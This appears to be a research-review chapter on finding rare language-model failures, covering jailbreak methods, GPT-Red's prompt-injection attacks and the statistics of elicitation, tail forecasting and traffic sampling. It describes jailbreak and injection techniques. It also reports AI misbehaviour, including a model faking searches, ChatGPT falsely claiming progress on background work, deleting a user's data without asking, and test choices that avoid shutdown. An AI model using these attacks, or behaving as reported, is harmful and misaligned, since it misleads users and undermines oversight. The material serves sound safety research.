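Another type of attack makes many small random changes to a prompt's surface features, such as spelling or layout, until one version works. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of a hundred attempts will succeed about 63% of the time. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) models an attacker who tries N variations of a prompt and samples M answers to each. Its main scaling variable is proportional to N × M, the total number of answers, so an answer to a new variation counts the same as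 another answer to an old one. Some of the attack's success may therefore come from the number of tries rather than the altered text, since even an unchanged prompt can fail on one try and succeed on another.

### Unusual formats and long conversations

Requests in ciphers and little-used languages are closer to what testers usually mean by strange inputs. They can get past a refusal, but according to *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025), they probably also make the answer worse. A model that reads a cipher poorly may comply without helping much.

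The performance loss caused by jailbreaks is disappearing as models become more capable. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks, including ciphers, on five Claude models from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6. More capable models lost less performance on biology questions, and Opus 4.6 at its highest effort setting lost very little under nearly all of the jailbreaks. But most of these jailbreaks don't get past the classifiers that developers now use to screen conversations. Failures on unusual formats may therefore be rare in deployed products but more harmful when they occur.

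A long conversation can be rare as a whole even when every message in it is ordinary. Constantin (2026) reports in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* that researchers at Cisco, which sells security products, got past chatbots' safeguards within five turns, with success rates of up to 88%.

A small study suggests that jailbreaks don't always need long conversations. In *ADVERSA* (2026), an attacking model held five conversations of up to ten rounds with each of three models. It succeeded twice against Claude Opus 4.6 and once each against Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Three of the four successes came in the first round, when the attacker presented the request as academic or professional work. The other came in the second round, after the attacker changed its approach. The successful prompts were fluent and fairly ordinary in form. Fifteen conversations are too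 few to establish how much extra rounds help.

### How recent models fare

Some recent models resist most jailbreaks, while others fail almost every time:

- Anthropic's models resisted most automated attacks in *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), which covered 7,826 harmful requests. The most successful method was a tree search, in which an attacking model repeatedly rewrites its prompts. It succeeded on 5.0% of requests against Fable 5, 8.5% against Opus 4.8 and 8.8% against Fable 5.1. An attempt counted only if at least four of five judge models confirmed it.
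- The research organisation FAR.AI looked for universal jailbreaks, which it defines as methods that succeed more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports many for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. For the two vulnerable models, expert guidance found about ten times as many as random search, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost of breaking each at under $300.
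- Kimi K3.1 Pro complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% when the attacker added the same short piece of text each time, as Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*.
- DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed on 98% to 100% of attacks in every area that FAR.AI tested, according to *Security Stress Test* (2026). A public jailbreak for the previous version still worked without any changes.

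These results show that fluent attacks still work, but they are weak evidence about whether strange strings work better. Gradient attacks need a model's weights, so outsiders can't run them directly on closed models such as Claude. A fair comparison would give both kinds of attack the same number of attempts on the same model and requests.

### Two explanations

Alexander Wei and colleagues proposed two explanations for jailbreaks in 2023. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) still uses them to classify attacks.

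Mismatched generalization occurs when safety training doesn't cover some of the inputs that a model learned to handle during its original training. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes these gaps as uncovered regions that an attacker can look for. This account places failures at the edge of the safety-training distribution. A cipher may fall outside that distribution, but so may a fluent question of a kind that the developers didn't think to include.

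The competing objectives explanation is that jailbreaks succeed when the model's training to follow instructions outweighs its training to refuse. This can happen on familiar inputs that safety training covered, so the explanation places these failures inside the input distribution. Perplexity can't distinguish this explanation from one that places them at the edges, because both can apply to fluent text.

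A more direct test is to look for signs that the model internally represents a request as harmful. If there are none, the effects of safety training may not extend to that kind of input. If the signs are present and the model still complies, something else has outweighed them.

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, carried out such a test on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. At each token, a model computes a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged these over 300 harmful prompts and over 300 harmless ones, and subtracted one average from the other. At the last token of the request, the difference gave them a direction for harmfulness. At a later token, just before the answer begins, it gave them a direction for refusal. They then measured how far successful jailbreaks moved the activations along each direction:

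| Type of jailbreak | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to play a persona | Present | Suppressed |
| Rewording the request | Suppressed | Present |
| Disguising the request as code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

The persona result fits the inside account, because the model complied even though its harmfulness signal was active. The code result fits the edge account. Rewording is harder to explain. The missing harmfulness signal suggests that safety training didn't cover the new wording, even though the text was fluent. But the model complied while its refusal signal was active, so these signals can't be the whole mechanism.

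The harmfulness signal returned once the model began writing a harmful answer, strongly for personas and rewordings and more weakly for code. Chua and colleagues then trained models to activate both signals together, which cut the average success rate of attacks by more than three quarters. This suggests that a weak link between recognising harm and refusing causes many jailbreaks. However, the training also included ordinary refusal examples, which may account for some of the improvement.

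*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* also supports the distinction between the harmfulness and refusal signals. Pushing a model's activations along the harmfulness direction made the model treat harmless instructions as harmful. Pushing them along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without reversing the model's judgment of harm. The paper also reports that some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal without greatly changing the harmfulness signal, as the inside account predicts.

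Ball and colleagues also found that different types of jailbreak change a model's activations in similar ways. For each type, they calculated the average change in activations when they added the jailbreak to a harmful request. Subtracting the change for one type often stopped other types from working. This held even between fluent jailbreaks and GCG's gibberish, while subtracting a random change of the same size had much less effect. Strange and ordinary text can therefore cause failures through partly the same internal mechanism.

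In most of the models Ball and colleagues studied, effective jailbreaks also reduced the harmfulness signal, which seems to conflict with the persona result in *HARC*. This may be because they checked their harmfulness direction by showing that it made models refuse harmless questions, so the direction may have captured refusal as well as harmfulness. They also found no clear relationship between how much a jailbreak reduced the signal and how often it succeeded. Most of this research used small open models, so larger models may behave differently.

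### Multiple-choice questions

Rewording a request as a multiple-choice question, a familiar format, can make models comply when they would otherwise refuse. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Choices Become Risks*, wrote 300 harmful questions in Chinese and English. They gave each one to 14 models, first as an open question and then in several multiple-choice formats where all four options were harmful.

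On the Chinese questions, GPT-4o's rate of harmful answers rose from 1% for open questions to 31% when it had to choose an option and explain the choice. DeepSeek V3.2's rate rose from 0% to 72.3%. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 reached only 5.7% and 1.7%. The rates usually fell when the question also asked for a concrete procedure, perhaps because this made the harm more obvious.

The harmful options mattered more than the multiple-choice format alone. In a test on four models, replacing them with harmless ones reduced the share of seriously harmful answers from 26.7–71.0% to 2% or less. Multiple choice is common in exams and surveys, and models usually refuse plain harmful requests, but the two together can cause a failure, much like the printing fault that occurs only under a combination of ordinary settings.

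The remedies that Chen and colleagues tried support both explanations. Adding an option to refuse cut GPT-4o's rate on the English questions from 34.3% to 1.3%, and DeepSeek V3.2's from 96.7% to 6.7%. These models could evidently refuse the same requests when given the option, so pressure to complete the task had probably outweighed their safety training. But Llama 3.1 8B's rate fell only from 70.0% to 64.7%.

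After further training on 210 examples of refusing harmful multiple-choice questions and 210 harmless questions in the same format, Llama's failure rate on 60 new harmful questions fell from 65% to zero. This fits the edge account, because the failures disappeared once safety training covered the format. With only 60 test questions, the true rate could still be as high as about 5%. An earlier attempt that used only harmful questions made the model refuse harmless multiple-choice questions too.

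Questions written by AI models were far more effective. GPT-5's rate reached 82.7% on Chinese questions written by GPT-5, and Claude Sonnet 4's reached 99.7%. Chen and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been closer to the border between acceptable and harmful requests. If so, the failures were near a true class boundary, but some of the answers may have been less clearly harmful. The newest models in the study date from late 2025.

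### A map of failures

*Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, February 2026) tries to map which kinds of prompts make models fail, instead of collecting the most successful prompts. It uses quality-diversity search, which looks for many different solutions that each score highly. One axis of the map measures how indirect a request is, from a plain question to an elaborate metaphor or hypothetical. The other measures how much authority the user claims, from none to that of an expert or administrator. Each axis has 25 steps, which gives 625 cells.

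The search starts with 100 varied prompts and places each in a cell. It then picks a prompt from the map, alters it, and sends the new version to the model under test. Half of the alterations shift the prompt along one of the axes, and the rest include paraphrasing it, adding an odd string or combining it with another prompt. Two judge models score the answer from 0 to 1 in ten categories of harm, and the highest category score becomes the prompt's score. The new prompt replaces the one in its cell if it scores higher. The search repeats these steps 15,000 times, and a cell counts as failing if its final score is above 0.5.

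| Model | Cells filled | Failing cells | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 394 | 370 (94%) | 0.93 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 227 | 146 (64%) | 0.73 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 452 | 0 | 0.47 |

Llama-3-8B failed across almost the whole explored map, so its failures did not appear to need an extreme value on either axis. GPT-OSS-20B's failing cells were mainly in two areas. One contained fairly direct requests with little or moderate claimed authority, the plainest part of the map. The other was along the edge where users claimed the most authority. Munshi and colleagues conclude that failures form extended regions rather than isolated points.

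They also tested Llama-3-8B behind a perplexity filter. The share of filled cells that failed stayed at 94%, which suggests that most of the failures did not depend on gibberish. But the search filled fewer cells, so the number of failing cells fell from 370 to about 310. A defence that rewrote prompts according to a set of principles reduced that number much further, to about 107. It did so mostly by reducing the number of filled cells, since 91.5% of those still failed. Judging a defence only by the share of failing cells would therefore miss most of this improvement.

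The paper argues mathematically that no continuous defence can remove such failure regions without also changing safe prompts. Its bound says that the harm score after the defence is at least

0.5 − LK × distance to the nearest safe prompt,

where L and K measure how quickly the harm score and the defence's output can change. Munshi and colleagues report that no defence violated the bound. But with their estimates for the perplexity filter, LK is about 144, so the bound falls below zero once a prompt is more than about 0.0035 from a safe one. A harm score can't be negative, so beyond that distance no result could have violated it. A single cell of the map is 0.04 wide.

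The map has other weaknesses as evidence about where failures lie:

- The researchers chose the axes, and neither measures how unusual a prompt is. Other axes could have given a very different picture.
- The map doesn't show density. A kind of request that users send every minute takes up one cell, as does one that nobody ever sends.
- Each cell keeps only its worst prompt. Llama-3-8B's map had an average of about 38 attempts per filled cell. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of failing, about 86% of the cells would still contain a failure.
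- The share of failing cells depends on the search. With the same number of queries to GPT-OSS-20B, PAIR filled 395 cells and only 73 of them failed.
- Models did the scoring. GPT-5-Mini placed the prompts on the axes, and the maps show stripes at particular levels of authority. The paper treats these as thresholds in the tested models, but a scorer that favours certain numbers could also produce them.

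The verdict that GPT-5-Mini is safe depends on the cut-off. A cell fails only if its score is above 0.5, and GPT-5-Mini's highest score was exactly 0.50. Its average was 0.47, so at least 70% of its cells would have failed with a cut-off of 0.4.

The limit of 0.50 may come from the scoring formula. The paper's settings list a weight of 0.5 between the judges' votes and their average probability. If the score is half one and half the other, an answer that both judges vote safe can never score above 0.5. That would explain why four search methods all stopped at 0.50 on this model. The verdict would then mean that the judges never both voted an answer unsafe. This would be more reassuring than the scores appear, but it would still depend on judges that nobody checked against human labels.

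The result also doesn't extend to every newer model. In a shorter search of 3,000 queries, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 85 failing cells, more than half of the cells the search filled.

### Attacks inside realistic documents

OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to attack its other models (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026, *GPT-Red*). It mainly learned prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something a model reads, such as a web page or an email, to make the model act against the user's wishes. GPT-Red and a group of defending models trained together, so each side had to adapt as the other improved.

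GPT-Red's attacks had to be realistic. It could usually change only one piece of content, such as a search result or message, or a few unimportant files, and automatic checks rejected attacks that broke the rules. In jailbreak training, which was a smaller part of the total, OpenAI also rejected conversations that a user wouldn't plausibly have. Even with these limits, GPT-Red found working attacks against every earlier GPT-5 model. In scenarios from a 2025 competition, it succeeded more often than human red-teamers.

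Attackers therefore don't need wholly strange inputs to succeed. But this doesn't show that failures are less common among strange inputs, because the training rules excluded many strange inputs. The successful attacks also had some unusual features. Early in training, GPT-Red tried simple commands to ignore previous instructions. Later, it wrote text that imitated the target model's own reasoning and placed it inside a realistic search result. This text, which a genuine search result would hardly ever contain, caused the failure. The rest of the input was ordinary, as it was in the picture file with one impossible colour.

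In a separate test, an attacker that could see the results of its earlier attempts succeeded more often than one that made the same number of independent attempts. GPT-Red also learned to look for each defender's weaknesses, and attacks that worked on one model often failed on another. The failures found in one model may therefore be a poor guide to where the next model will fail.

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. GPT-Red's success rate against the new model in the competition scenarios was below 4%. Resistance to attacks that imitate a model's reasoning rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6. These gains fit the edge account, since the failures became much rarer once training covered them. The training also helped against kinds of attack that OpenAI had deliberately left out of training, but less completely. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and 89% of those,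 depending on the test set. OpenAI chose attacks that had already succeeded against earlier models, so these figures don't measure the failure rate in deployment.

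## Rare bad outputs from plainly worded prompts

GPT-Red and most other attackers keep changing a prompt until the model complies. Sometimes they could just repeat the same prompt, because a model that refuses a plain request on one try may comply on another.

### Failures without a sharp border

The software that runs a language model usually picks each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 1, the software picks each token with exactly the probability the model assigns it. At temperature 0, it always picks the most likely token (greedy sampling), so the same prompt should always produce the same answer.

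Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 9,999 times in 10,000 and complies the other time. The prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour, is 1 in 10,000. A tester who sends the prompt once will almost certainly see a refusal, but one who sends it 10,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

Each prompt x has an elicitation probability e(x) between 0 and 1, so the failure set has no sharp border, and the tester has to choose how high e(x) must be for a prompt to count as a failure. The failure rate is the average of e(x) over the input distribution.

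Two very different models can have the same failure rate. In one, a single prompt in 10,000 fails every time and the rest never fail. In the other, every prompt fails once in 10,000 tries. For the first model, it makes sense to ask where the failing prompts lie. The second model's failures follow the input distribution exactly, so most of them occur on whatever people ask most often. A tester can distinguish the two by resending prompts that have failed once. The chance that such a prompt fails again is

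average of e(x)² / average of e(x),

which is 1 for the first model and 1 in 10,000 for the second.

### The same request 10,000 times

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how often plainly worded harmful requests get harmful answers by chance. They took 313 requests from a standard test set, such as how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details, and added no jailbreak. They sent each request to five small open models, first with greedy sampling and then 10,000 times at temperature 1. Another model scored every answer for harmfulness.

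| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With greedy sampling, Llama-3.1-8B failed on about five requests, and a red team that stopped there might have looked for something unusual about those five. After 10,000 tries, it had failed on about 232. The prompts stayed the same, so for most of those requests, random sampling determined whether the model refused or gave a harmful answer.

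With so many answers, even a very accurate judge can distort the result. If the judge wrongly flagged one refusal in 10,000, about 63% of the requests would appear to have a harmful answer even if the model had always refused. Olmo's lower figure suggests that false alarms don't explain most of Llama's result, since a false-alarm rate of about 2 in 100,000 would account for all of Olmo's 17.9% but only a small part of Llama's 74.0%. However, the judge may have made more mistakes on one model's style of answer than on another's, and Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges are fallible.

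### Estimating small probabilities with an unsafe copy

Sampling 10,000 answers to every prompt takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. Reliability engineers use this method to draw trials from a distribution where failures are more common, then reweight them to correct for the difference. Angell and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and treated the model's answer as the random trial.

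The failure-rich distribution comes from an altered copy of the model. The researchers found a refusal direction in the model's activations by comparing harmful with harmless prompts, much as Chua and colleagues did, then partly removed it so that the copy refused less often. They kept the copy close to the original either by blending the two models' probabilities at every token or by letting the copy write only the first few tokens before the original wrote the rest. They chose the settings using a tenth of the requests.

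The copy's reweighted answers gave about the same estimates as plain sampling, with 10 to 20 times fewer of them. The method could estimate a harmful-answer probability of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers, while plain sampling has only a 5% chance of producing even one harmful answer in that many. The method needs the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on closed models.

### Harmless rewording

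Angell and colleagues then asked Grok-3 to reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around the model's safeguards. The rewordings mostly kept the meaning, but they often changed the elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude. One request asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. These are the estimates for the original and for the riskiest of its 25 rewordings:

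| Model | Original wording | Riskiest rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 9 in 10 million | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 in 10 million | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 in 10,000 | 45% |

The smallest estimates are the least certain. Plain sampling can't confirm a probability of 1 in 10 million with 10,000 answers, and importance sampling underestimates the probability if the altered copy rarely produces the kind of harmful answer that the original would. The high estimates are more reliable, because plain sampling from the riskiest rewordings quickly produced harmful answers. Qwen's starting probability is high enough for plain sampling to detect, and the change is still more than 2,000-fold.

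For Llama, the riskiest version asked for the "leading method to encourage xenophobic stances". This is understandable but slightly stilted, so unusual wording may still have played a part. A tester who tries one wording of a request therefore learns little about the others. A real user who rephrases a question after a refusal is trying another wording, and may unintentionally find one that produces a bad output.

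### Forecasting the worst prompt

A developer can test thousands of prompts before releasing a model, but users may send billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict the highest elicitation probability in a large set of prompts from a much smaller set. Their method works as follows:

1. Draw a test set of prompts from the same source as the larger set, and measure the elicitation probability e of each.
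2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log e), which rises as e rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores. Plot each against the logarithm of the share of test prompts that score at least as high, and fit a straight line.
4. To forecast the worst of n prompts, extend the line to a share of 1/n, read off the score and convert it back to a probability.

The fitted line has the form

log(1/n) = aψ + b.

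Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, explains why the line is straight. For a broad class of distributions, the share of values above a high threshold falls exponentially as the threshold rises, so the logarithm of that share falls in a straight line. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores behave this way.

Suppose that, among 1,000 test prompts, the line passes through an elicitation probability of one in a million for the top 1% of prompts and 1 in 10,000 for the top 0.1%. Written as powers of ten, these are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, so the exponent has shrunk by a third. On a straight line in ψ, it shrinks by the same proportion with every further tenfold increase in prompts:

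| Number of prompts | Forecast for the worst prompt |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or about 1 in 60 |

In this example, a developer who sampled each of the 1,000 test prompts once would almost certainly see no failure. But according to the forecast, a set of 100,000 prompts would contain one that produces a failure about once in 60 tries.

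Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 prompts about each. To avoid sampling billions of answers, they mostly calculated the probability that a model would write one particular sentence containing the information. Of their forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value.

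Across all the sizes they tried, only 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. The average error was a factor of about 50, so the other forecasts must have missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Most of the probabilities were so small that even these misses made little absolute difference. Underestimates are more dangerous for a developer than overestimates. The method underestimated 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

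A smaller experiment came closer to ordinary sampling. The researchers drew at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 prompts about a substance, and counted an answer as harmful if it contained a key term. They kept only substances for which no prompt in a first test had produced harmful answers more than half the time. When a later prompt exceeded that rate, the method predicted it 75% of the time.

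Jones and colleagues also used the forecasts to choose between two red-teaming models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote better attack prompts than Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the researchers assumed it cost 10 to 100 times as much per prompt, so the same budget might buy 50,000 Haiku prompts or 5,000 Sonnet prompts. Over 223 choices, the forecasts picked the model that would find the riskier prompt 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the model that won more often. The overall gain is modest, but the forecasts were right 79% of the time when the risks of the two models' best prompts differed by a factor of more than 100, which is when the choice matters most.

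### A few risky prompts or many safe-looking ones

Random sampling can spread failures over many prompts. If a model answers n prompts once each, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) … (1 − eₙ).

If a model is given 100,000 prompts, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a bad output, the chance of at least one bad output is 63%, even though testing any single prompt would almost certainly reveal nothing wrong. Jones and colleagues found that this total risk could be high even when no individual prompt was likely to produce a bad output.

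Even so, much of the risk often came from the few worst prompts. In the worked forecast, if the straight line holds, the ten worst of the 100,000 prompts account for about half of the expected harmful answers, and the worst hundred for about nine tenths. So the choice of prompt matters despite the randomness, and a tester who sampled repeatedly from a few prompts chosen at random would probably miss the worst ones.

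The prompts in both studies were fluent but not typical of what people send. Angell and colleagues used harmful requests, which are rare in ordinary traffic. Jones and colleagues instructed a model to write prompts meant to make another model reveal a particular fact. Both studies show that plain requests for forbidden help can succeed, but not that everyday questions carry a similar risk.

Angell and colleagues also tried 20 harmless prompts that might elicit flattery and 20 that might elicit invented facts, such as a question about the mating habits of the Pacific Tree Octopus, which doesn't exist. Llama-3.1-8B sometimes said it could find no information and sometimes described the animal. The researchers say they used these leading prompts because typical harmless ones produce bad answers too rarely to measure practically. They suggest building a model of ordinary users and using it to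 estimate failure rates.

Jones and colleagues' second experiment varied the prompts more naturally. They generated 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as law, sales and medicine. A system prompt is the standing instructions that tell a model what kind of assistant to be. They then asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one option gave it more power or kept it from being shut down. From a sample of the system prompts, they forecast the highest probability that any system prompt would lead the model to choose such an option, with an average error of 5 percentage points. An ordinary job description can therefore change how likely a model is to choose badly, although the questions were artificial.

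### Searching for natural prompts

Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained investigator models to write varied, readable prompts that would make a target model produce a given unwanted output. The investigator models succeeded on every request in a subset of a standard collection of harmful requests, and made the target model invent facts 85% of the time.

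Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has studied behaviours too rare to show up in ordinary testing. According to its profile on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, it trains agents by trial and error to write realistic prompts that bring out a described behaviour in open models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. It also calculates a lower bound on how often and how strongly the answers show the behaviour. The bound is useful because a search that learns only from outright failures gets almost no feedback when failures are very rare.

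These searches show that readable prompts can bring out behaviour that ordinary tests miss. But a prompt can be realistic even if no user ever sends it, and the 85% success rate is for prompts that the investigator chose for their effect. To measure how often ordinary use causes failures, researchers have to start with ordinary conversations.

### Everyday conversations that go wrong

WildChat, the largest public collection of such conversations, contains about a million exchanges with ChatGPT from April 2023 to May 2024. Users got free access in return for letting researchers publish their anonymised chats. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) analysed 100,000 of the English conversations after removing jailbreaks, explicit material and some invalid inputs. Claude Opus 4.6 judged that something had gone wrong in 63% of them, and that in 79% of those cases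 the user gave no clear sign of noticing.

Most of these were failures of quality, such as a confident wrong answer or a reply that missed the point. The judge worked from a list of signals, such as whether the user seemed frustrated, instead of reading the conversation. The most common type of failure involved a user leaving abruptly, which satisfied users also do. The 63% may therefore be too high.

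Potts and Sudhof took the users' messages from 2,000 single exchanges and had four newer models, from 2025 and 2026, answer them. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. They generated the new answers at temperature 0, so the remaining failures were the models' most likely answers to everyday messages, not unlucky draws.

Narrower products can fail more often, depending on what counts as a failure. *EduWild* (2026) examines 900 conversations with chatbots that teachers set up for their students. In 53.8% of the conversations, the chatbot skipped a step the teacher required, but it gave incorrect content in only 10.1%.

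*EUDAIMONIA* (2026) describes a test set of opening messages from WildChat conversations. The messages are English small talk to which ChatGPT gave replies that broke one of the researchers' design rules. Because real users sent these messages, the replies are good examples of failures inside the input distribution. But the set includes only messages that led to failures, so it can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

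### Rare failures in ChatGPT traffic

OpenAI has the private data to look for rarer and more serious problems. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Before a release, they take a uniform random sample of recent conversations, remove the old model's last reply and have the new model write a replacement. A grading model then counts instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, they repeat the count on real traffic.

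Most of these failures are rare but common enough for random sampling to find easily. GPT-5.2 fabricated facts in about 268 of every 100,000 replies. When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, prohibited harassment rose from 32 to 70 per 100,000. Some users ask for harassing content, so the harassment figures include both ordinary use and deliberate misuse.

Calculator hacking is a clearer case of an interior failure. GPT-5.1 had learned to use its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Users needn't do anything strange to trigger it. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that GPT-5.1 did it at a similar rate when answering old WildChat messages, which people had written two to three years earlier for other models. The failure therefore appeared because of a change in the model.

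Sheahan and Carroll had five OpenAI models answer about 100,000 WildChat conversations. The estimated rates of different failures spanned four orders of magnitude, and 95% were within a factor of about 11 of the rates in real traffic. The estimates were much less accurate for problems linked to long tasks with tools, which people rarely attempted in 2023, so failure rates measured on one year's ordinary use only partly predict those in another year's.

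Williams and colleagues also compared random traffic with a set of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the rate of a failure changed by at least half between one model and the next. Random traffic correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them, and the difficult prompts in only 7, which is about chance. Thirteen cases are few, but the result fits OpenAI's experience with GPT-Red, whose successful attacks on one model often failed on another.

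The forecasts still had large errors. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, but the true rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues think this was mainly because the simulation didn't reproduce the live product closely enough. So the risk of failure in the same conversation can depend on the technical set-up. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming that each failure would stay as common as it had been with the previous model, though they did better where rates had changed a lot.

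Tests made from real conversations are also harder for a model to recognise. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classified as tests about 5% of real conversations, about 5% of the simulated ones, and at least 98.9% of the examples in each group of traditional tests. If models behave better when they recognise a test, artificial prompts will understate how often they fail in ordinary use.

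### What random traffic leaves out

According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), simulated deployment can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages, so the company still relies on red teaming for the rarest failures. Potts and Sudhof cite an estimate that ChatGPT handled 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025. That limit is high for a product with so many messages, because a failure in one message in 200,000 would happen about 13,000 times a day. A failure in one message in ten million would happen 260 times a day, but a sample of a million messages would have only about a 10% chance of containing one.

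The simulation also generates only one new reply per conversation, so it measures the average elicitation probability but not how that probability varies between prompts. A rate of 35 in 100,000 could come from a few conversations that nearly always fail or from many that occasionally fail. Developers could tell which by generating another hundred replies to each conversation that failed. Angell and colleagues measured this variation, but for harmful requests.

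### Incidents from real use

Individual cases show that failing prompts can be plainly worded. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), OpenAI had models look for ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse and work out whether the assistant had caused it. Such conversations were about twice as likely as others to break OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave.

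In one case, a user who had just felt a strong earthquake asked ChatGPT where the epicentre was. ChatGPT relied on out-of-date sources, named a different earthquake, and insisted on its answer when the user objected. Thousands of people ask this question after any large earthquake, so it is common in the deployment distribution at that moment. But the earthquake the user felt was too recent to appear in the training data, which puts the question at the edge of the training distribution.

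Another user asked for an Excel macro to delete selected data under certain conditions, but didn't specify whether it should clear some cells or remove whole rows. ChatGPT assumed it should remove rows, without asking, and the user reported losing all their data. This kind of request is common, but its ambiguity puts it near a true class boundary, since a slightly different wording would have made the other macro correct. Potts and Sudhof found the same behavior in newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went ahead without asking for clarification in 21.7% of their 2,000 exchanges, down from 39.5% for the original ChatGPT replies.

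A third user waited for hours because ChatGPT had said it would work in the background, which it couldn't do. When the user asked about progress, ChatGPT first said it was making progress and later said it couldn't do the work.

Sheahan chose these cases as illustrations, so they don't show how often such failures occur. The search also started from signs that users were unhappy, so it will tend to miss users who never realise an answer was wrong.

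## How to divide a search budget between the edge and the inside

A developer who can sample real traffic and run a red team has to decide how much to spend on each. The best division depends on what the tests are for as well as where the failures lie.

### An example with two kinds of traffic

Suppose 99.9% of the messages a chatbot receives are ordinary, and one in a million of them causes a failure. The other 0.1% are of kinds that people rarely send, and one in 10,000 of them causes a failure. An unusual message is therefore 100 times as likely to fail as an ordinary one. But in a billion messages, the ordinary part produces about ten times as many failures:

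ordinary: 999,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 999

unusual: 1,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 100

A tester who tries 100,000 messages of each kind will probably get the opposite impression. The chance of seeing at least one failure among the ordinary messages is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000,

or about 9.5%. The unusual messages produce ten failures on average, and the tester is almost certain to see at least one. The likeliest report therefore has about ten failures at the edge and none inside, although 91% of the failures that users meet are inside.

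Let w be the share of traffic that is unusual, and let p₁ and p₂ be the failure rates of ordinary and unusual messages. The two parts produce equally many failures when (1 − w)p₁ = wp₂, which means

p₂ / p₁ = (1 − w) / w.

For w = 0.1%, this break-even ratio is 999. Unusual messages would have to fail about once in 1,000 tries, instead of once in 10,000, to cause half of all failures.

### Finding any failure

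Sometimes a single failure is enough, for instance to show that a safeguard can break or to give engineers a case to study. If a tester runs n₁ ordinary and n₂ unusual tests, the chance that they all pass is

(1 − p₁)^n₁ × (1 − p₂)^n₂.

Moving a test from the ordinary part to the unusual part always lowers this chance of finding no failures, so every test should go to the unusual part. The traffic shares don't affect this choice because they don't appear in the formula. A 50% chance of finding a failure requires about 7,000 unusual tests or 700,000 ordinary ones. Ordinary tests are the better choice only if an unusual test takes more than 100 times the resources.

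This calculation assumes that the tester knows which messages fail more often. Software engineers have long disagreed about how much it helps to divide the inputs into classes when the tester doesn't know this. Partition testing, which includes equivalence partitioning, tries inputs from every class, while random testing ignores the classes. *Proportional sampling strategy* (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001) traces the dispute to two textbooks of the late 1970s. One called random testing probably the poorest method, and the other recommended it for the final tests of a program.

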